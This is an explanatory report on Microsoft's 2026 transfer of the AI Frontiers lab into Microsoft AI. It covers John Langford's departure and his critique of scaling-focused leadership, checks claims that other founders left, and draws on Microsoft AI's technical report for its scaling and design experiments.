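# Researcher departures from Microsoft after AI Frontiers moved into Microsoft AI in 2026

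## What were AI Frontiers, Microsoft Research and Microsoft AI?

AI Frontiers was a lab of about 50 people inside Microsoft Research, Microsoft's research division. From October 2023 it worked mainly on agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In early September 2026 Microsoft moved the lab into Microsoft AI, the organisation that builds the company's own AI models. On 6 November John Langford, who had helped to found the lab, wrote in a blog post, *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026), that he had left and that the lab was over. He added that every other founding leader seemed to have come to a similar conclusion.

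By the summer of 2026, all three organisations were doing AI research, but they differed on who should choose the work and what it was for. Much of the later quarrel came from these differences.

### Microsoft Research

Microsoft set up Microsoft Research in 1991. Its staff publish openly, sit on conference committees and take on student interns, much as academics do. In its introduction to *Global Talent*, a video by AI Frontiers director Ece Kamar, Microsoft describes the division as advancing the state of the art of computing and supporting early-career faculty and outstanding students throughout the world, without mentioning products.

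Researchers at Microsoft Research traditionally picked their own problems. Before Kamar ran AI Frontiers, she was a senior researcher in Microsoft's Adaptive Systems and Interaction group. In an interview with Nicole Halmi for *Role Models in AI*, a series by the education non-profit AI4ALL, she said she had "complete freedom" over what to focus on. She was one researcher speaking about one group, but Langford describes a similar culture and criticises it. By 2023, he thought research had to be more organised than was typical at Microsoft Research to succeed.

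This freedom can lead several groups to build the same thing. Langford knew of at least four efforts to write a pipeline, the chain of software that turns raw data into a trained model. Only one of the four, AI Frontiers' own, was in a code repository open to all of Microsoft Research. He stresses that such a pipeline takes a lot of work, so the duplication wasted considerable effort.

### AI Frontiers

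The case for a new lab came out of the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in late 2022. According to Langford, other research groups were by then putting so much support and focus into their work that one person with a clever idea was likely to move too slowly and to lack the strong baselines needed to convince others. A baseline is the existing method against which a new one is measured. Someone with a better way to train a language model has to show that it beats a good model trained in the ordinary way, and making that good model takes a team. If the comparison model is poor, nobody can tell whether the new method would also improve a strong one.

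Several colleagues agreed with him, and they organised AI Frontiers within Microsoft Research. Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2024) dates the lab's founding to October 2023. Langford wrote his account after leaving, in some disappointment, but Rafah Hosn had described the same pressure earlier, while she still worked there. Hosn was a product manager whose job, according to her Microsoft Research profile, was to help create the organisation. In a Microsoft Research podcast, she recalled that a team could once pilot an idea for three months and then take a year to turn it into a product. Now, she said, four other innovations would surpass the idea within those three months.

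Microsoft Research described AI Frontiers as a "non-geographical, mission-focused lab", so its members did not all share an office. Langford places it "mostly somewhere in the messy middle" between a top-down lab, where managers set the agenda, and a bottom-up one, where researchers do. Disagreements were sometimes quite hard to resolve. Microsoft Research described the same compromise more favorably, promising both the freedom to pursue high-impact ideas and "focused, collaborative execution".

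The lab's papers support some of this. The one on Fara-1.5, an agent released in June 2026, has fifteen authors rather than one. By that summer the lab's page listed 266 items, including publications, software tools, videos and news, though that count doesn't measure the quality of the work. Langford thought the lab was succeeding in doing pioneering things, particularly for its size, but as a founder he would be inclined to think so. He also says it was held back by limited computing power, which he calls an "often-severe bottleneck".

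Kamar led the lab throughout the period that Microsoft's pages cover. Microsoft Research's profile lists her as Managing Director, Microsoft Azure's *Ece Kamar posts* as both Managing Director and Distinguished Scientist, and *Global Talent* as corporate vice president and lab director. She researches AI systems that work reliably alongside people in the open world. She also had a large part in building up Microsoft's responsible AI work, an internal effort to make its systems reliable, unbiased and trustworthy.

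Langford came from a more theoretical side of the field. He worked at Microsoft Research's New York lab and was known for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. He is the original author of Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source program for learning quickly from very large streams of data. Microsoft's *John Langford* profile lists him as program chair in 2012, general chair in 2016 and president-elect in 2017 of ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. He announced his departure on the machine learning blog he had run for many years. Much of what outsiders know about the end of AI Frontiers comes from that one post. His standing is a reason to take it seriously, but he was also a party to the dispute.

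On its page Microsoft Research sets out three areas of research for the lab:

- *Adaptive agents.* The aim was agents that run for a long time and learn, reason and adapt as they move between tasks. Current agents fall short of this, and the lab called the shortfall a "capability gap".
- *Agentic robustness.* Here the gap was one of reliability. An agent that succeeds in a demonstration may fail in ordinary use, and the lab wanted consistent performance in real conditions. A paper of April 2026 in the lab's feed, on finding the step at which a web agent went wrong, is the kind of work that fits here.
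- *Agentic ecosystems.* This was about what happens when many agents work with one another and with people. One project, Magentic Marketplace, is a simulated market in which researchers can watch agents trade.

Three of the lab's projects illustrate this in practice. AutoGen is what Langford calls an orchestration framework, software that developers use to make several agents work together. Each agent is usually a language model with its own instructions and tools, and AutoGen passes messages between the agents. One agent might write code and another might run it and send back the errors, repeating until the code works or a person steps in.

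Magentic-One is a ready-made team of this kind, which the lab built on AutoGen. A lead agent makes a plan and assigns the steps to four others, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The lead agent tracks progress and makes a new plan when the team gets stuck.

Fara uses one small model instead of a team. It takes a picture of the screen as input and outputs where to click or what to type next. The first version, Fara-7B, has seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which makes it small enough to run on a personal computer.

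Besides agents, the lab worked on language models and ways to train them. Microsoft Research lists Phi, a family of small language models, and AgentInstruct, a method for generating training data, among the lab's past work. A group in New York that included Langford was developing new ways to design and train models.

### Microsoft AI

Microsoft AI was formed slightly after AI Frontiers. On 19 March 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan were joining the company to form Microsoft AI (*Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, 2024). The two had founded Inflection, an AI start-up, and several of its staff came with them. Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI and Simonyan its chief scientist.

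Nadella first asked Microsoft AI to advance Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and "other consumer AI products and research". He moved the existing teams for Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser under Suleyman. OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, was to continue supplying the underlying models, and Microsoft would build products on them. Nadella made no changes to organisations outside Microsoft AI, so AI Frontiers, then five months old, stayed in Microsoft Research.

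Microsoft had a contractual reason to rely on OpenAI. Sharon Goldman and Jeremy Kahn reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (2025) that the companies' deal barred Microsoft from independently pursuing artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. It also barred Microsoft from training any model that needed more than a set amount of computing. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told them. The terms applied to the whole company, but Langford does not mention them in his account of the lab.

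Microsoft AI released its first in-house models in August 2025, and on 6 November it announced a team to build the most advanced models it could. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) named it the MAI Superintelligence Team and said he would lead it. By "humanist superintelligence" he meant very advanced AI that stays under human control and serves people, often in a particular field such as medicine. He wanted the team to be "the world's best place to research and build AI, bar none". Goldman and Kahn reported the same day that Microsoft was now free to build its own most advanced models while continuing to work with OpenAI. Suleyman told them the company would need several years to be fully on that path.

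Four months later, Microsoft moved most of the consumer business out of Suleyman's control. On 17 March 2026, Nadella and Suleyman told staff in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* (2026) that a single Copilot organisation would serve both consumers and businesses. Jacob Andreou, until then head of product and growth at Microsoft AI, would lead the Copilot experience and report to Nadella. Suleyman would stay involved in product strategy, but he wrote that the change was meant to let him put all his energy into superintelligence and deliver world-class models over the next five years. Nadella wanted those models to score well on evaluations and make AI cheaper to serve to customers, and he also wanted "the next set of research breakthroughs". Research was therefore still part of the remit on paper, alongside two aims that are much easier to measure.

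Microsoft AI was also hiring researchers from outside. The technology news site GeekWire reported in *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* that Ali Farhadi, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab in Seattle, would join Suleyman's organisation. Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna of the University of Washington would join with him, as would Sophie Lebrecht, the institute's former chief operating officer. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna would keep their university posts.

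The first large result came on 2 June 2026, when *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) announced seven models for text, code, images, speech and transcription. The flagship was MAI-Thinking-1, a medium-sized model with 35 billion parameters active at a time. It is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem before answering. Microsoft AI trained it from scratch and without distillation, the common shortcut of training on another model's output. Microsoft AI reported that it solved about 53% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a hard test of software engineering, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These are the company's own results, but they make it clear that by the summer Microsoft AI could build competitive models by itself.

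The "hill-climbing machine" of the title was Suleyman's name for the organisation he wanted, one that keeps improving as it applies more computing power, better data and sharper evaluation. In the keynote accompanying the launch, Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the speaker told developers that "intelligence is now a function of compute" and expected the computing power behind leading models to grow another thousandfold within a few years. In July, Alina Maria Stan reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (2026) that Microsoft was using the new models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features of its apps.

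According to GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026), by late August Farhadi was head of the Superintelligence team, which was working almost entirely on Microsoft's own frontier models. His emphasis was rather different from the keynote's. He expected companies to compete next on cost, reliability, specialisation and deployment at scale, more than on building larger models that win benchmarks. He thought that for a lot of business work, a narrow model of equal quality at a fraction of the cost was "a no-brainer".

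By this time, Microsoft AI and AI Frontiers were working on some of the same problems. In June, Suleyman was promoting reinforcement learning environments, in which an agent practises a company's tasks and learns from the results. AI Frontiers' Fara-1.5 paper, from the same month, was about learning environments for agents that use computers.

The two still differed in how they handled new ideas. AI Frontiers published its research and contributed to open source as a matter of principle. Microsoft AI issued technical reports with its June models and let developers tune them, but GeekWire noted that Microsoft had not open-sourced its frontier models. Farhadi told GeekWire that his team had "a long list of things that we believe we should be doing". The team put off much of that list to focus on its main mission.

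## What happened when AI Frontiers was moved in September 2026?

Microsoft moved AI Frontiers into Microsoft AI in early September 2026. No memo, press release or spokesperson's statement about the move seems to have become public, and the known press reports date from November, after Langford's post. Public information about the move comes mostly from that post and Microsoft's web page about the lab. Langford and Microsoft agree that the move took place, but they give very different impressions of what was left afterwards.

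### From July to November

Microsoft Research revised the lab's page on 10 July. The page still described AI Frontiers as a lab "within Microsoft Research", with Kamar as corporate vice president and lab director, and nothing on it indicated a move. It listed 53 team members, consistent with Langford's figure of about 50, and five alumni.

The lab was publishing until shortly before the transfer, and its public output gave no sign that it was winding down. In June it published SentinelBench, a test for agents that must monitor something over a long period, and on 15 July it published an article on training small language models to negotiate. Langford's post links to two more papers from August. One is about a faster way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, and the other proposes a change to the transformer, the neural network design that nearly all current language models are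 built on.

In late August GeekWire interviewed Farhadi about the Superintelligence team's plans. He talked about models for particular fields, including a healthcare model that Microsoft was building with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, using the clinic's data. AI Frontiers does not come up in the published interview, although the lab joined Microsoft AI only days or weeks later.

Langford dates the transfer only to "early September". He does not say who decided on it or how the staff found out. He says it happened "non-consensually", which suggests that at least some of the lab's leaders opposed it or had no say.

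Microsoft updated the lab's page on 14 September, and the new text is the nearest thing to an official account of the transfer. According to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft wrote that AI Frontiers had joined Microsoft AI and would continue its research on agents and models there. Kamar's titles were the same as in July.

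On 1 October Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, reported that Lee, a former head of Microsoft Research, was leaving the company. The following week Langford gave a keynote at the Conference on Language Modeling in San Francisco, where the main conference was scheduled for 6 to 8 October (COLM, 2026). Part of the talk, whose slides have the file name "Research at AI Speed", was about the lab's code for training small models. He was therefore still presenting AI Frontiers' work in public about a month after the transfer, though he doesn't say whether he had left Microsoft by then. He could have left at any time between early September and 6 November, when he published his post.

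Reports followed that weekend. The headline of Dobler (2026), *Microsofts KI-Labor AI Frontiers endet laut Mitgründer Langford*, presented the lab's end as Langford's claim. Rana Amin (2026), in the Egyptian newspaper Youm7, attributed the group's end to disagreements over its direction and priorities. Amin's headline called Langford the founder of AI Frontiers, but Langford says he was one of several people who organised it. These reports repeat his version of events, so they should not count as independent confirmation of it.

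### Was the lab over?

Microsoft's page described the lab as continuing elsewhere in the company, but Langford called it "over". EconoTimes pointed out that he did not specify whether he meant the group he had helped to organise or the wider lab.

The rest of his post suggests the first. He sends his best wishes to "the folks I leave behind", so he did not think that everyone had gone, and he does not claim that all the work had stopped. He describes losing a particular way of working. AI Frontiers had settled its own direction through sometimes difficult arguments between its researchers and leaders, and it had shared its code with the rest of Microsoft Research. A lab can lose that and still keep its name, director and subject, so on this reading both accounts can be true.

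They also date from different times. Microsoft updated the page within about two weeks of the transfer, too early to know how it would turn out, so its sentence about continuing is best read as a plan. Langford wrote two months after the transfer, when he had some experience of Microsoft AI. Because the page was last updated in September, it also can't show whether Kamar or anyone else was still there in November.

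Microsoft's page and Langford's account could conflict on one point, which is whether model research continued. Microsoft promised on its page that research on both models and agents would continue. Langford's group in New York did model research, and he writes that inside Microsoft AI he could not get new ideas used or even seriously considered. If that is right, the promise was already in doubt for at least one group by November. But he also writes that much of the lab's work was on agents, and he does not say whether the agent researchers fared better.

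Neither document is strong evidence by itself. Langford was leading one group and was unhappy with the result. Microsoft's page was publicity, and Microsoft does not seem to have checked it very carefully, so its exact wording deserves little weight. In July the button for Fara opened an article about Phi-4, a different model, and the button for Magentic-UI opened one about Magentic-One.

### The case for merging

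Langford writes of the transfer that "on the surface this could make sense", because combining two AI organisations creates opportunities to concentrate effort. He says AI Frontiers was ahead of Microsoft AI in some areas and behind it in others, but doesn't list them. He also says Microsoft AI was much larger.

His count of at least four training pipelines supports this. To build one, a team has to collect and clean a lot of text, convert it into a form the model can process, spread the training over many processors and test the result. A mistake at any stage can make the model worse without causing an obvious failure, and teams working separately each have to find the same mistakes.

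The teams also find it hard to compare results, because one team's better model may come more from cleaner data than from a new method. A shared pipeline would give every team the strong baselines that Langford had wanted from the start.

AI Frontiers had already tried to deal with this by keeping the code of many projects in one shared repository, called a monorepo. The repository included what Langford calls a "proven-capable edge scale pretraining codebase". Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. "Edge scale" models are small enough to run on a device such as a laptop.

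It is less clear how far the four pipelines justify this particular merger, because Langford does not say which teams were building the other three. If some of those teams were in Microsoft Research, moving AI Frontiers out did not bring them together. It may have made things worse by taking away the people who maintained the one pipeline that everyone could see. Langford also does not say whether Microsoft Research kept access to the code after the transfer.

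The pipelines may also have had different purposes, since code for training a model that fits on a laptop will not necessarily work for one the size of MAI-Thinking-1. If Microsoft AI's own pipeline was one of the four, some of the apparent duplication may have been reasonable.

Computing power is probably a better argument for merging, since AI Frontiers was often badly short of it. In March, Nadella had promised "the talent and compute" for the superintelligence effort. The Decoder took his remarks as a sign that Microsoft now saw building its own models as a strategic priority. The transfer therefore moved the lab into the organisation to which the chief executive had promised computing power. Langford still left, and he doesn't say whether his group got any more of it after the move.

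The lab's research also suited Microsoft. GeekWire described the March reorganisation as an attempt to gain traction as AI shifts from chatbots to agents that act on a user's behalf, and AI Frontiers had been working on agents for nearly three years. Fara looks like the kind of cheap, narrow model that Farhadi had recommended to GeekWire, and the lab's work on robustness fitted his emphasis on reliability.

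There was a sensible case for combining the two, at least for the agent work, but it depended on Microsoft AI being willing to take up what the newcomers brought. Langford found that it was not, and he blames its leaders' preference for scaling, which means improving models with more size, data and computing power. A more ordinary reason may also be that Farhadi's team was already postponing many of its own ideas to concentrate on its main models, and the ideas of a lab that arrived in September would have had to compete with the postponed ones.

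### AutoGen, Fara and the internships

Dobler asked what the transfer would mean for companies that build on AutoGen. In the short term it probably means little, because AutoGen is open source and companies that already use it can keep and modify their copies whatever Microsoft does with the team. Bug fixes and security patches are more of a concern, since a reorganisation can easily leave people less time to write them.

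Microsoft still named AutoGen and Fara among the lab's projects on the September page, but this is weak evidence about their future. Microsoft Research had already listed both under "Past work" in July, two months before the transfer, so the transfer can't have been the reason for that label. The label didn't mean that work had stopped either, because the lab had published its paper on Fara-1.5 in June. The heading may have just separated released projects from the research areas listed further down the page.

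New publications will be slow to show whether the lab really continued, because research usually appears months after the work is done. The lab's April paper on finding where a web agent went wrong, for example, was on the programme for COLM in October. Research published in the autumn would mainly reflect work done at Microsoft Research. Work that the lab started after September would be better evidence, but some of it may not appear until 2027.

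It is also unclear how much of that work outsiders will be able to see. Farhadi told GeekWire that he remained "a big advocate of open source" and did not rule out releasing open models, but GeekWire saw no near-term plans to do so. He was talking about Microsoft AI's own models, before the lab arrived, so his answer doesn't settle whether a later version of Fara would be released openly. It does suggest that an open release would need a decision in Microsoft AI, whereas it had been normal practice at AI Frontiers.

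Langford is more definite about internships, writing that the lab's people will take no interns in the coming year. He says he is sorry because he had often enjoyed working with interns. Students commonly apply in the autumn for the following summer, so the news was immediately useful to anyone hoping to intern with them in 2027.

He does not give the reason. Microsoft AI may have decided against taking interns, or the researchers who would have supervised them may have left or been too unsure of their own position to offer places. His remark is about the people from AI Frontiers, so Microsoft Research and the rest of Microsoft AI may still have been taking students. Without interns, the lab's researchers lost extra help and a way to get to know people they might later want to hire, and students lost a way to work on its projects without first getting a permanent job at Microsoft.

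## Who left, and where did they go?

Public evidence clearly shows only one person, John Langford, leaving Microsoft after it moved AI Frontiers into Microsoft AI. In the post announcing his departure, Langford wrote that every other member of the founding leadership team "seems to have come to a similar conclusion", but he did not name them or say where they had gone. Within two days, a blogger had restated that remark as a claim that several founding researchers had left.

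A departure is fairly certain if the person announces it, a new employer lists them among its staff, or an established news outlet reports it from its own sources. Peter Lee's separate exit easily meets this standard. In *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, Herrera (2026) reported for Fortune that Lee planned to become the team's AI adviser. Langford's departure also meets it because he announced it in a post. For any other original leader of AI Frontiers, the only known evidence of a departure is one hedged remark by Langford.

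### Langford's own exit

Langford wrote that he had "situated my folks as best I could and left". He appears to have left Microsoft altogether, since he explains why he did not return to Microsoft Research, though he does not say so explicitly. EconoTimes also understood him to have left the company. He mentions what he could not do "when I was in MAI" (Microsoft AI), so he left after the transfer. EconoTimes notes that Microsoft has called him a founding member of its New York research lab.

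He did not name a new employer in the post, and neither did EconoTimes nine days later. The closest he came was to say he was fortunate that "many other people in the world" could see the value of research. He may have had offers by then, but the remark would fit a company, a university or a start-up equally well. The posts he shares online and changes to his profile would not be much better evidence, because people often promote the work of friends elsewhere, and many remove an old employer from a profile well before they announce a new one.

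He is also vague about what happened to his group. "Situated" suggests that he tried to find good positions for its members before he left, but they could have been in Microsoft AI, in Microsoft Research or at another company. His good wishes to the people he left behind show that some stayed in Microsoft AI, but he doesn't say who or how many.

### Who were the founding leaders?

The lab had a recognised leadership group early on. According to Rafah Hosn's Microsoft Research profile, written while she was helping to create the organisation, she worked closely with "the Leadership Team". Microsoft does not seem to have published a list of the group's members, so outsiders have to infer the membership from job titles in old talks and staff pages.

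Ece Kamar was certainly on the founding team. In January 2024, three months after the lab's founding, she was its managing director and took part in a public discussion of its work. Microsoft Research's *Panel Discussion* (2024) gives the titles of all four speakers, including one other from AI Frontiers, Ahmed Awadallah, a senior principal research manager. His title makes it likely, but not certain, that he was also on the founding team.

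Another speaker, Sébastien Bubeck, was by then a vice president at Microsoft GenAI, a different part of the company. He may have had an earlier connection with the lab. The data behind the lab's web page include a long list of account names, and one of them, "sebubeck", looks like his. Even if Langford thinks of him as a founder, Bubeck can't count as a departure caused by the transfer, because he was working elsewhere in Microsoft more than two years before it.

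It is less clear whether Hosn was on the leadership team. In a Microsoft Research podcast, the host introduced her as a partner and group product manager for AI Frontiers who had recently taken on the role, and Hosn said she worked under Kamar. She had her own team and took part in projects from the first idea to delivery, which sounds like a leadership job. But in her profile, she is described as working "closely with" the leadership team, which would be a little odd if she were on it.

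Saleema Amershi is another possibility. Microsoft Research's staff page for the Adaptive Systems and Interaction Group, where Kamar used to work, lists Amershi as a senior principal research manager, the same title as Awadallah's. The page is undated, so it doesn't show what she did at AI Frontiers in 2023. Other researchers may have managed groups too. The lab's July 2026 page listed only Kamar under "Leadership" and everyone else, including Langford, under "Team" without job titles.

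That leaves Kamar and Langford as near-certain members, Awadallah as a likely one, and Hosn and Amershi as possible ones. "Every other" founding leader could therefore mean only two or three people, or more if the team included people whose titles from that period are not public.

### What did Langford mean by "a similar conclusion"?

In one short paragraph, Langford says that he left, that other people in the world value research, and finally that the other founding leaders seem to have reached a similar conclusion. The most natural reading is that they had also left or were about to.

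The remark could also mean something weaker. Someone who decided to leave in October could still be employed in December because of a notice period or because shares are due. Someone could also leave Microsoft AI for another team at Microsoft. Langford considered this, and talked to people at Microsoft Research about going back. The weakest reading is that the others only agreed with him about Microsoft AI's leaders, but this fits poorly with the paragraph, which is about what he did in response to the problem.

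He was in a good position to know, because he had helped set up the lab with these people. He had also known at least one possible member of the team, Hosn, since at least May 2019, when they appeared together on a Microsoft podcast about reinforcement learning. But "seems" suggests that he had not heard a definite decision from everyone. He also had some reason to present the exits as a group, because his complaint looks more like a judgement on Microsoft AI, and less like a personal disagreement, if every founder left.

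Langford gives no dates for the others, and some people had left the lab before September. Microsoft's July page already listed Rajan Chari, Victor Dibia, Dylan Foster, Andrey Kolobov and Paul Mineiro as alumni, so none of them left the lab because of the transfer. Langford's "every other" might still include any of them who had been a founding leader.

His remark is therefore decent evidence that at least one other founding leader had left or was planning to, since he is unlikely to have written it if they had all planned to stay at Microsoft AI. It gives little indication of which leaders those were.

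### The known departures

Only one row of the table contains a name. The other gives what Langford wrote about his fellow founders, which has not yet been confirmed.

| Person | Role at AI Frontiers | Date of exit | Destination | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Langford | Co-founder; led a group in New York | Between early September and 6 November 2026 | Not named in his post | His own announcement |
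| Other founding leaders, unnamed | Founding leadership team | Not given | Not given | Hedged remark by Langford |

**Confirmed to have stayed.** Nobody by name, as of November. The best evidence is about Kamar, and it dates from September.

**Position in November not established.** This applies to everyone else who may have been a founding leader, and to Langford's colleagues in New York:

- *Ece Kamar.* Microsoft's September page still named her as director, so she was probably in charge just after the transfer. No report of her leaving seems to have appeared. The exit of a corporate vice president might well have attracted some attention, so this counts slightly in favour of her having stayed.
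- *Ahmed Awadallah.* He was on the July team list and was an author of the June paper on Fara-1.5. No report of his leaving seems to have appeared either. His work on agents was closer to Microsoft AI's plans than Langford's work on new ways to train models, which may have made staying more attractive.
- *Rafah Hosn.* She was on the July list. In the Microsoft Research podcast she said she had worked in research, product and engineering before coming "full circle" to research. Another move of that kind could take her out of the lab without taking her out of Microsoft.
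- *Saleema Amershi.* She was on the July list too, and neither Langford nor EconoTimes mentions her.
- *Langford's New York colleagues.* Langford links to three papers as examples of the group's work, but he does not say which of the co-authors belonged to it or what they did after he left.

Langford's remark that every founding leader had left is hardest to reconcile with the case of Kamar, the lab's director, because Microsoft's website still listed her in that role two months after the lab moved. The website could well have been out of date, since large companies are often slow to update theirs. Langford may also have been counting people who had decided to leave but not yet resigned, or he may have been wrong about one of the leaders.

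Microsoft's staff pages can't settle the question. The Adaptive Systems and Interaction group's page listed Kamar as a member but gave her title as director of AI Frontiers, so someone had evidently updated her title without removing her from her old group. The same page lists Kolobov as a principal research manager, although the lab's July page lists him as an alumnus. He may have left AI Frontiers and stayed at Microsoft, or Microsoft Research may not have updated the group's page.

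Counting the people who later disappear from the July list would not work well either. Three people on it have account names that start with "t-", which Microsoft commonly uses for interns, and an intern missing from a list in November would most likely have finished a summer placement. The data behind the page also contain more than 30 account names that match nobody on the July list, either as staff or as alumni, probably because Microsoft once displayed these people as members and later removed them. Someone comparing an old copy of the page with a new one could easily mistake three years of ordinary turnover for a mass departure in one autumn.

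Research papers have a similar problem. Publication takes time, so an author who gives a Microsoft affiliation on a paper published in November could have left in September. A new affiliation does show that the person has moved, but not when or why.

Authorship of one of the lab's papers does not prove that someone belonged to the lab. The Fara-1.5 paper names Sahil Gupta and Yash Pandya, who are missing from the July team list. They may have worked in other teams, or they may have left the lab in the weeks between the paper and the list. Either way, their absence is unrelated to the September transfer.

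### How one remark became several departures

In a blog post of 8 November, *Closing AI Frontiers shows raw scale replacing research*, Andrew O'Shei (2026) claimed that Microsoft had dissolved the group, prompting Langford to leave "alongside several founding researchers". O'Shei teaches mobile app development at Université Paris 8, and the only source he gives is Langford's post.

O'Shei changed Langford's remark in several ways. Langford wrote about a leadership team, which may have included managers such as Hosn who were not researchers, but O'Shei wrote about founding researchers. O'Shei also dropped the word "seems" and said that people had left, where Langford had said that they reached a similar conclusion. O'Shei replaced "every other" with "several", which sounds more cautious but suggests that somebody had counted them. A reader who saw only O'Shei's version would reasonably think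 that a group of known people had resigned together.

O'Shei was imprecise in other places too. He called Langford the lab's "lead", although Microsoft had named Kamar as its head since at least January 2024. He also wrote that Microsoft AI had shifted the focus away from agent frameworks such as AutoGen. Langford complains that collecting and refining data was far from what his own group did, but he doesn't say that work on AutoGen suffered. O'Shei's post still has some use as commentary, but it can't serve as a second source for the departures.

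Dobler and Amin were more careful about who had left, and their headlines refer only to Langford. Amin also drew on a message on X in which Langford described the experience as difficult and painful. The message clarifies how he felt about leaving, but not what the other founders did.

EconoTimes did the most checking. Its reporter, Elias Mercer, also used Microsoft's page, but the only other person he named from the lab was Kamar, whom Microsoft presented as having stayed. He didn't quote Kamar or a Microsoft spokesperson. He reported only that Langford had left, and omitted Langford's remark about the other founding leaders.

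## Why did Langford say he could not work inside Microsoft AI?

Langford's reasons mix things he saw for himself with conclusions about what other people believed and wanted. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. *The former Inflection staff who lead Microsoft AI believe in scaling and are "aggressively not research".* This is Langford's reading of other people's beliefs.
2. *In an organisation that only scales, most of the effort goes into getting, making and refining data.* He infers this from the leaders' beliefs and treats it as obvious.
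3. *His group was developing new methods, and he could not get them used or even seriously considered.* This is an observation from his own time there.
4. *Microsoft AI did not really want the people from AI Frontiers.* This is a reading of motives. He says there was "plenty of evidence" for it but doesn't give any.
5. *Concentrating only on scale is "both misdirected and not fun".* This is a judgement, partly about strategy and partly about what he enjoys.

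Langford saw firsthand what happened to his own ideas, but outsiders have little evidence to check his account against. They can check his claim about the leaders' beliefs much better, because in June 2026 Microsoft AI published a technical report of more than 100 pages on how it built its first reasoning model.

### Is Microsoft AI "aggressively not research"?

Langford does not name the leaders he means or say which part of Microsoft AI his group joined. Suleyman and Simonyan, the two Inflection founders at the top of Microsoft AI, are the obvious candidates. But by late August the Superintelligence team was run by Farhadi, who came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and whom Langford doesn't mention.

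Scaling matters at Microsoft AI. Its *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the team's pre-training as "a simple scaling approach" and lists "simplicity is sustainable" among three design principles. The team's next model, MAI-Base-2, has 80 billion parameters active at a time, compared with about 35 billion in the June model, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story.

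The technical report nevertheless describes a lot of research, at least in the ordinary sense of controlled experiments on what makes a model better. Microsoft AI tests proposed changes on a "scaling ladder", a series of models with the same design, ranging from 365 million to about 36 billion active parameters. It trains models of several sizes with the change and compares them with the existing series. A change that keeps helping as the models get larger becomes part of the standard design for the next round.

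To measure the improvement, the team first fits a curve to its existing models:

L = A × C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and C is the computing used to train it. A and α describe how the loss falls as computing increases, and E is the loss that no amount of computing would remove. When a model using a new method reaches a certain loss, the team uses the curve to work out how much computing the existing design would have needed to reach the same loss. It divides that figure by the computing the new model used and calls the result the efficiency gain. A gain of 1.3 means the existing design would need 30% more computing to do as well.

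This is very close to what Langford calls returns to research, and Microsoft AI found large ones. The second version of its design would have needed 69% more computing than the fifth to reach the same quality, a gain of 1.69. Some of the changes were to the model's "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process each token (a word or piece of a word). The repeated redesigns suggest that Microsoft AI was interested in research.

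In one experiment, the team compared its own layout, which puts experts in every other layer, with the more common layout, which puts them in every layer. The best version of the common layout needed about 3% less computation for the same quality, but Microsoft AI's layout reached that quality in about 82% of the time on the actual chips, so the team kept it.

However, many of the methods came from elsewhere. The team took its pattern of attention layers from Google's Gemma 3 and used a method from Nvidia for compressing data between experts. Its optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training, was AdamW, which dates from 2017. For reinforcement learning, the team adapted a published algorithm, adding a control that keeps the model's answers from becoming too uniform or too random and a limit that prevents sudden destructive updates. These changes helped training continue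 for thousands of steps.

Langford's group in New York was more ambitious about methods. He says it wanted to develop "new fundamental capabilities", and his examples are a new training objective, a new optimiser and a change to the transformer. "Aggressively not research" is wrong as a literal description of Microsoft AI, but he may have meant that its leaders had no interest in this more fundamental kind of research. The technical report is consistent with that narrower complaint but doesn't prove it.

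### The case for scaling

Langford accepts that plenty of evidence shows bigger models make better predictions, and that for a business the returns to scale are "far more predictable than returns to research". He calls the preference for scaling an "understandable failure mode" because scaling is straightforward and people get tired of balancing it against innovation.

Predictability matters a lot to a company deciding how to spend billions. With a curve like Microsoft AI's, a lab can train some small models, extend the line and estimate how good a much larger model will be before paying for it, but it can't make that estimate for a method nobody has invented yet.

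Results from small models can also be misleading. Microsoft AI warns that "the apparent benefits of model innovations or new datasets often diminish" as the computing budget grows, and it had seen a worse problem with data. It had prepared two mixtures of training text, one that was about half computer code and another with much more science and mathematics. Smaller models trained on the science-heavy mixture did better on a science test that the team had kept out of the training data.

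The team then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, using about 20 trillion tokens. On the same science test, the science-heavy model was ahead early on, but the code-heavy one overtook it about halfway through training. The team suspected two science sources that contained a lot of near-duplicate text. These sources made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and only 0.3% of the other, and had probably helped a small model more than a large one. If changing the proportions of data can cause such a reversal, a team has good reason to be careful with a new architecture that has only worked in small models.

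Mistakes at full size also waste a lot of computing time. Microsoft AI's main pre-training run for the June model used 8,192 chips and lost 51 hours to faults and slowdowns. That was about a tenth of the total, so the run must have taken around three weeks. Even good changes can make training less efficient. When the team moved to a design with more and smaller experts, and doubled the number of chips, the share of the chips' capacity in use fell from 22% to about 16%. The team had to improve its software to get back to 20%. New designs start without the years of software tuning that engineers have put into standard ones.

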